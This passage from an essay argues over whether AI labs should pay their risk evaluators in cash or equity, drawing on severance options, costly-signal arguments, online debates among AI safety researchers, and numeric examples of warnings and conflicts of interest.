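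A lab that defers its risk staff's pay would gain the same kind of leverage, because it would still hold several years of a leaver's money. The contract should allow the lab to cancel that money only if a reviewer outside management finds that the leaver knowingly failed to report a risk, and should state that criticising the company is never grounds for doing so. The lab could also place the cash with an outside trustee, so that an angry executive couldn't refuse to pay it.

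### Severance or continued vesting?

An employee who resigns over a danger normally loses her unvested equity, even if nobody threatens the pay she has already earned. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that no equity vests there until staff have stayed for six. He said that because he left early, he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. But he still held equity in OpenAI, a rival and his previous employer. A lab should also ask its risk staff about shares in competitors, since these could give them a reason to exaggerate the lab's problems.

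OpenAI told staff in December 2025 that it would end its six-month wait for equity. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the aim was to let new employees take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they received any equity. The change was part of the competition for staff, but it would also help a new evaluator who finds something alarming in her second month.

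A lab could go further and promise money to risk staff who lose their jobs, or feel they have to resign, after raising an alarm. The table compares the options for an evaluator with a $300,000 salary and $1.5 million in unvested stock units.

| Terms | What she receives after leaving | Effect of a 4% fall in the share price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary vesting | Nothing | None, because she has lost the units |
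| Guaranteed severance of one year's salary | $300,000 | None |
| Continued vesting | Units worth $1.5 million today | She loses $60,000 |
| Units converted to fixed cash | $1.5 million | None |

Guaranteed severance is simple and quick to pay, but here it replaces only a fifth of what she gives up. Continued vesting protects the whole amount but ties her to the share price for up to four more years, so she has a financial reason to keep any public criticism mild. Converting the units to cash avoids both problems, provided the lab uses an average share price from the weeks before she raised the alarm. If the lab already pays its risk staff in cash instalments, it only needs to continue the instalments.

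A promise this generous could attract false alarms. Someone who planned to leave anyway, or expected to be fired for poor work, might report a weak concern to collect $1.5 million. To qualify, she should have to send the concern and her evidence in writing to the board's risk committee before any dismissal process begins. The outside reviewer would decide whether she held the concern honestly and on reasonable grounds. She shouldn't have to be proved right, since most unlikely dangers never happen. The lab could also pay the full amount only to people it dismisses, and a smaller severance to those who resign.

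If two people a year qualified for the full amount, the lab would pay $3 million, a twentieth of the $60 million it would cost to replace equity for 100 risk staff.

The law offers AI staff less certain protection. In a June 2024 open letter described by Sayidali and colleagues, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also cover a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. It was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed the group it covers, according to Winshell's *California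 AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An employee who relies on such laws may spend years in court before she receives any money, whereas a severance clause could pay her in the month she leaves.

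## Is there a case for paying risk staff in equity anyway?

Some people who take AI risk seriously see advantages in continuing to pay evaluators in equity. Much of the public argument goes back to *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, which Adam Scholl posted in September 2024 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Scholl wrote that nearly everyone responsible for sounding the alarm at AI companies could lose huge sums if they did, and that the companies could avoid this simply by paying them in cash.

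### Warnings that cost something to give

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied with the strongest objection he knew, which was that an evaluator who loses money by giving a warning shows that she believes it. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that is convincing because someone who didn't mean it would be unlikely to accept the loss. Greenblatt added that colleagues may trust an evaluator more if the company treats her like any other employee.

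He still favoured cash. He wrote that the case for normal equity would be pretty good if every evaluator were an incorruptible altruist, because the money would not bias their judgement and they would still have something to lose. But he did not think this was true at AI companies. He also thought that giving up money is a weaker signal when everyone knows you don't care about it.

One reply to the objection was that an evaluator should estimate the risk objectively, and the company should then do what it had already promised to do at that level of risk. If the company's response depends on how loyal she seems or how much the warning cost her, the process is broken. Greenblatt agreed, but he did not expect AI companies to have a sound process and thought pay should suit the one they have. He added that even in a good process, it is tricky to decide the right actions in advance.

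To see what the two sides disagree about, suppose an evaluator tests 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. She warns freely if she is paid in cash, but only when she is fairly sure if she is paid in equity.

| | Paid in cash | Paid in equity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous models she warns about | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Safe models she warns about | 18 of 90 | 5 of 90 |
| Chance that a warning is right | 33% | 55% |
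| Chance of danger when she says nothing | 1.4% | 4.5% |

If executives delay a release only when a warning is more likely right than wrong, they will ignore every warning from the cash-paid evaluator and release all ten dangerous models. With an equity-paid evaluator, they would stop six of the ten. If they instead investigate every warning, they can catch nine with the cash-paid evaluator but still only six with the equity-paid one.

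So equity can make warnings more credible, but in this example it also leaves three more dangers unreported. The gain also depends on her staying quiet mainly about false alarms. If equity led her to withhold a third of her true warnings and a third of her false ones, each remaining warning would be exactly as credible as before. A lab whose executives ignore warnings would do better to repeat the tests, which would show them directly whether she is right.

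Another commenter suggested paying evaluators nothing until somebody proves them right, and then giving them a huge prize. This is nearly the reverse of a costly signal, because colleagues would have good reason to discount warnings from someone who could get rich if the warnings proved right. Others objected that the plan would exclude competent people without another income, and that an evaluator short of money is easier to influence.

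The point about trust is harder to assess, because nobody seems to have measured it. Greenblatt argues that colleagues will see evaluators as members of their own group and more readily accept costly decisions from them. But loyalty affects the evaluators too. Arndorfer and Minto worried that bank control staff come to share the views of the people they work beside, and an evaluator who feels loyal to a product team will find it harder to delay or block its launch. Pay also does little to show that someone belongs when most people don't know what their colleagues earn. Evaluators who share an office and a job ladder with the engineers will probably seem like ordinary colleagues whether or not they hold equity.

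### Who is listening?

A costly signal works only if the audience can see that it is costly. A commenter on a later post, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, said that an employee can tell her colleagues that a delay is bad for her equity as well as theirs, and they know this is true. Outsiders, though, struggle to work out what is in a company's interest, and many believe that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. The commenter thought it was better to have no visible stake when speaking to them.

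The public reaction to warnings in September 2026 fits this. After the heads of four large AI companies agreed that development should slow down, President Trump suggested they had ulterior motives, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis for AI*. Some sceptics said OpenAI and Anthropic had financial reasons to delay going public. Some people assumed the executives would profit from slower development, even though it could cost them a great deal.

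Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested equity when he resigned from Anthropic that month, but his resignation is a weaker example of a costly signal than it first seems because he was not risk staff. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

The lost equity does not explain why Coxon's warning spread, because Axios reported the loss only after his post had gone viral. Fortune (2026) counts his departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading labs since 2023, and suggests that the earlier ones did not have quite the same effect. They include an open letter in July in which more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support ways of pacing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders, who had far more to lose than Coxon did.

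Coxon also kept his shares in OpenAI. At a Stanford event, the political scientist Robert Reich asked him why, and whether the shares undermined his credibility. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered, according to NDTV. He agreed that it was "blood money" and that giving it up would put him on higher moral ground. He said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything.

By the logic of costly signals, Coxon's remaining shares should make him more believable, because he had criticised both companies and the shares would probably fall if people took his warning seriously. Reich instead treated the shares as a mark against him, and many listeners would do the same. If the purpose of equity is to make risk staff credible, it may work with their colleagues but fail with regulators, journalists and the public.

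### Carlsmith's decision

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is an unusually open account of why someone worried about AI would accept equity. Carlsmith was leaving a grantmaker to help Anthropic design Claude's character and the document that describes how Claude should behave. He put the probability that AI would destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. He acknowledged that equity could make him less inclined to push for things that would harm the company commercially, and planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or watch the shares lose value.

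Scholl asked Carlsmith in the comments why he was comfortable taking equity at all. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real. Equity could bias a safety evaluation, and even if an equity holder saw the facts clearly, what was best for her might not be best for the world. He agreed that refusing equity would go far towards solving this, but said the sum was too large to turn down casually. He could donate much of it, and he also wanted security, freedom to choose his work, and money to help his family and perhaps raise children. He decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider as he learned more about the role.

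These are reasons for one person to accept equity when the alternative is to earn much less, but they don't give a lab a reason to prefer equity. If Anthropic had offered him the same value in cash, he could still have donated it or spent it on his family, though he would have missed any later rise in the shares.

Carlsmith drew a similar distinction. He separated paying safety staff a comparable amount in cash from paying them substantially less, or informally pressuring them to give up their equity voluntarily. He was unsure which norm would be best. Lower pay or pressure to give up equity would place the cost on the people who care most about safety, whereas a lab that replaced equity with cash would bear the cost itself.

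His conflict of interest may also be largest when it matters most. He thinks there could come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race to build more powerful AI, and wishes he were more confident that it would. The evaluator with $3 million in shares loses $120,000 if her warning lowers the share price by 4%. If she advised the company to drop out and the shares fell 80% as a result, she would lose $2.4 million.

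Risk staff who donate could lose matching funds if they were paid in cash instead of equity. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, has described a scheme in which the company matches relatively early employees' equity donations three to one, on up to half their equity. Later employees get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. Under the later terms, someone who donates a quarter of a $600,000 grant sends $300,000 to charity. If the match didn't cover cash, the same gift from a cash salary would send only $150,000. A lab that moved its evaluators to cash should therefore match their cash gifts too, or it would be cutting the pay of those who donate.

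### Are committed people swayed by money?

Thomas, who holds Anthropic equity himself, replied to Scholl that the equity hardly affects his decisions. He said he can't remember ever thinking about his shares when arguing inside the company for something commercially costly, and that deciding to pledge half his equity to charity felt easy. He added that if his equity strongly influenced him, he would put much more effort into reducing his taxes.

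Thomas, whom Hindustan Times describes as a safety employee, repeated the point in September 2026. He wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" if it made people 1% more likely to survive AI.

There is no reason to doubt that he meant it, but evaluators seldom face a choice like that one. Suppose an employee with $3 million in shares would only just give them all up for one extra percentage point of survival. At the same rate, a warning that costs her $120,000 is worth giving only if it adds at least:

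1% × ($120,000 ÷ $3 million) = 0.04%

Someone who would do it without hesitation presumably has a much lower threshold. But nobody can measure how much one evaluation adds to humanity's chances of survival, so she has to guess, which leaves room for wishful thinking. A commenter on Carlsmith's post made this argument in reply to someone who wondered whether a person swayed by equity was right for the job. The commenter wrote that it will rarely be obvious that survival is at stake, and that even honourable people rationalise when things are unclear.

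Another reader told Thomas that not thinking about money is poor evidence that it has no effect. Thomas accepted that outsiders had no particular reason to believe him. The advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment also believed they were nearly unbiased, and were wrong by millions of dollars. None of this shows that Thomas is biased, but he said other people might differ from him. A lab can't easily tell in advance which of its evaluators are like him, so its pay rule has to work for those who aren't.

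He argues more convincingly that people's surroundings affect them more than their shares do. He thinks living in Berkeley or San Francisco has easily ten times as much influence as equity on how someone approaches these questions, and he lists wanting to keep a high-status job and not wanting to hurt people's feelings among his own biases. The experiments with advisers on fixed fees suggest he is right that bias survives without a financial stake. A lab should therefore not expect cash pay to remove all bias. But that is no reason to keep equity, since pay for a hundred people is much easier to change than their social circles, and a lab can deal with both.

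Thomas's argument about donations is more awkward for supporters of cash. He says his colleagues' donation goals are so similar to his own that he would have 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed even if he owned no equity. The problem extends beyond the company. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of money for AI safety depends on AI companies' stock market listings. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. An evaluator paid entirely in cash might therefore still hope for a high share price because it would fund work she believes in. Cash removes only her incentive of personal gain, although that is nearly all of the incentive for someone with a mortgage and no plans to give money away.

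Even Thomas thought fairly seriously about committing all his equity to donations, or never taking possession of it, mainly so that outsiders could see that at least one Anthropic employee was free of this bias. He agreed that the case for doing so was stronger for Carlsmith, whose role might make visible independence more important.

### Would shares make her fear a disaster?

Supporters of equity can also argue that an evaluator who must keep her shares for years will worry about anything that could ruin the company. As the earlier calculation showed, this gives her a reason to report likely dangers, but it may not outweigh what she would lose by reporting unlikely ones.

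In practice, staff often don't hold their equity for long. In October 2025, about 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion, according to CzechCrunch's *Včera ajťáci, dnes mají miliony dolarů na účtech*. They made $11 million each on average, and 75 reached the limit of $30 million. New staff must wait two years to sell. An employee who sold $11 million of shares in 2025 will keep that money even if a model she approved causes a disaster in 2027.

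A lab could give risk staff a stake in its survival by paying them in shares they can't sell for ten years. Deferred cash would also do this, with less harm, because it wouldn't give them a stake in the lab's growth. Suppose the lab owes an evaluator $1.5 million, payable over several years. If the lab collapses, she becomes one of its creditors and may lose nearly all of the money, just as she would with $1.5 million in shares. If her warning delays a launch and the shares fall by 4%, she loses nothing, whereas she would have lost $60,000 if she held shares instead.

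For this to work, the deferred pay must still be at risk if the company fails. American companies sometimes put deferred pay in a rabbi trust, which managers can't spend but creditors can claim if the company becomes insolvent. This arrangement would suit a large lab better than a start-up with six months of cash left, where a delay prompted by a warning could itself cause the company to fail, so risk staff would again lose money by giving one.

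Either arrangement would probably do little to change anyone's attitude to the worst cases. A person who thinks a model might kill millions of people already has a better reason to speak up than the value of her deferred pay.

### Would cash attract worse people?

Carlsmith worries that safety staff will be harder to recruit if they earn substantially less than others. He thinks many strong AI researchers are somewhat interested in safety but also care a lot about money, and that they would work on making models more capable instead. This is a good argument against asking evaluators to give up equity for nothing. It applies much less if the lab replaces the equity with cash of the same value plus a premium, which a company of Anthropic's size can afford.

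Some good candidates would still turn down any amount of cash because they want a share in the company's growth. How much this matters depends on how many dangers the replacements would miss:

dangers that reach executives = share of dangers found × share of those reported

Suppose a team on equity finds 90% of dangers and reports 80% of what it finds, so executives learn of 72% of them. A team on cash that reports 95% of what it finds does at least as well if it finds 76% of dangers, about a sixth fewer than the equity team. If equity led staff to withhold only a few reports, say 3%, the lab could accept hardly any loss of talent. Nobody knows the real figures, and the cash team's weakness might be hard to notice, since it would consist of dangers nobody found.

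The case for equity is strongest for rare specialists, such as someone who can judge whether a model would help make a biological weapon. If only a handful of people can do the work and the best of them insists on shares, a lab might reasonably give her shares and have someone without equity write the conclusions.

### If executives can overrule them anyway

Greenblatt thought a key question was how much of the problem comes from evaluators failing to raise concerns, and how much from the rest of the company failing to heed them. If the rest of the company is most of the problem, changing evaluators' pay will achieve little. Carlsmith notes that leaders have outsized equity and influence. CzechCrunch reports that, according to court testimony in May 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had a stake worth about $30 billion. The chief executive, Sam Altman, however, says he holds no shares.

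Leaders may also have non-financial reasons to keep their equity. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Holden Karnofsky explained why his wife, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, had no immediate plan to give all of hers away. Her shares carried important votes, so giving them up could affect who governed the company. An ordinary evaluator has too few votes to have that effect.

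Executives can overrule an evaluator, and how much this weakens the case for cash depends on how often they listen. The evaluator in the earlier example warns about nine of ten dangerous models when paid in cash and six when paid in equity. If executives act on half her warnings either way, they stop 4.5 dangerous releases when she is on cash and three when she is on equity. If they never act, her pay makes no difference. Equity does better only if they act on fewer than a third of her warnings when she is on cash but still act on half when she is on equity. That could happen at a company where people trust only those who share their financial interests, but the board of such a company should probably worry about the executives first.

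An honest report can also matter after executives have ignored it. Directors, outside reviewers or a court may later ask what the company knew when it released the model. If the evaluator softened her conclusion to protect her shares, the executives can truthfully answer that nobody warned them.
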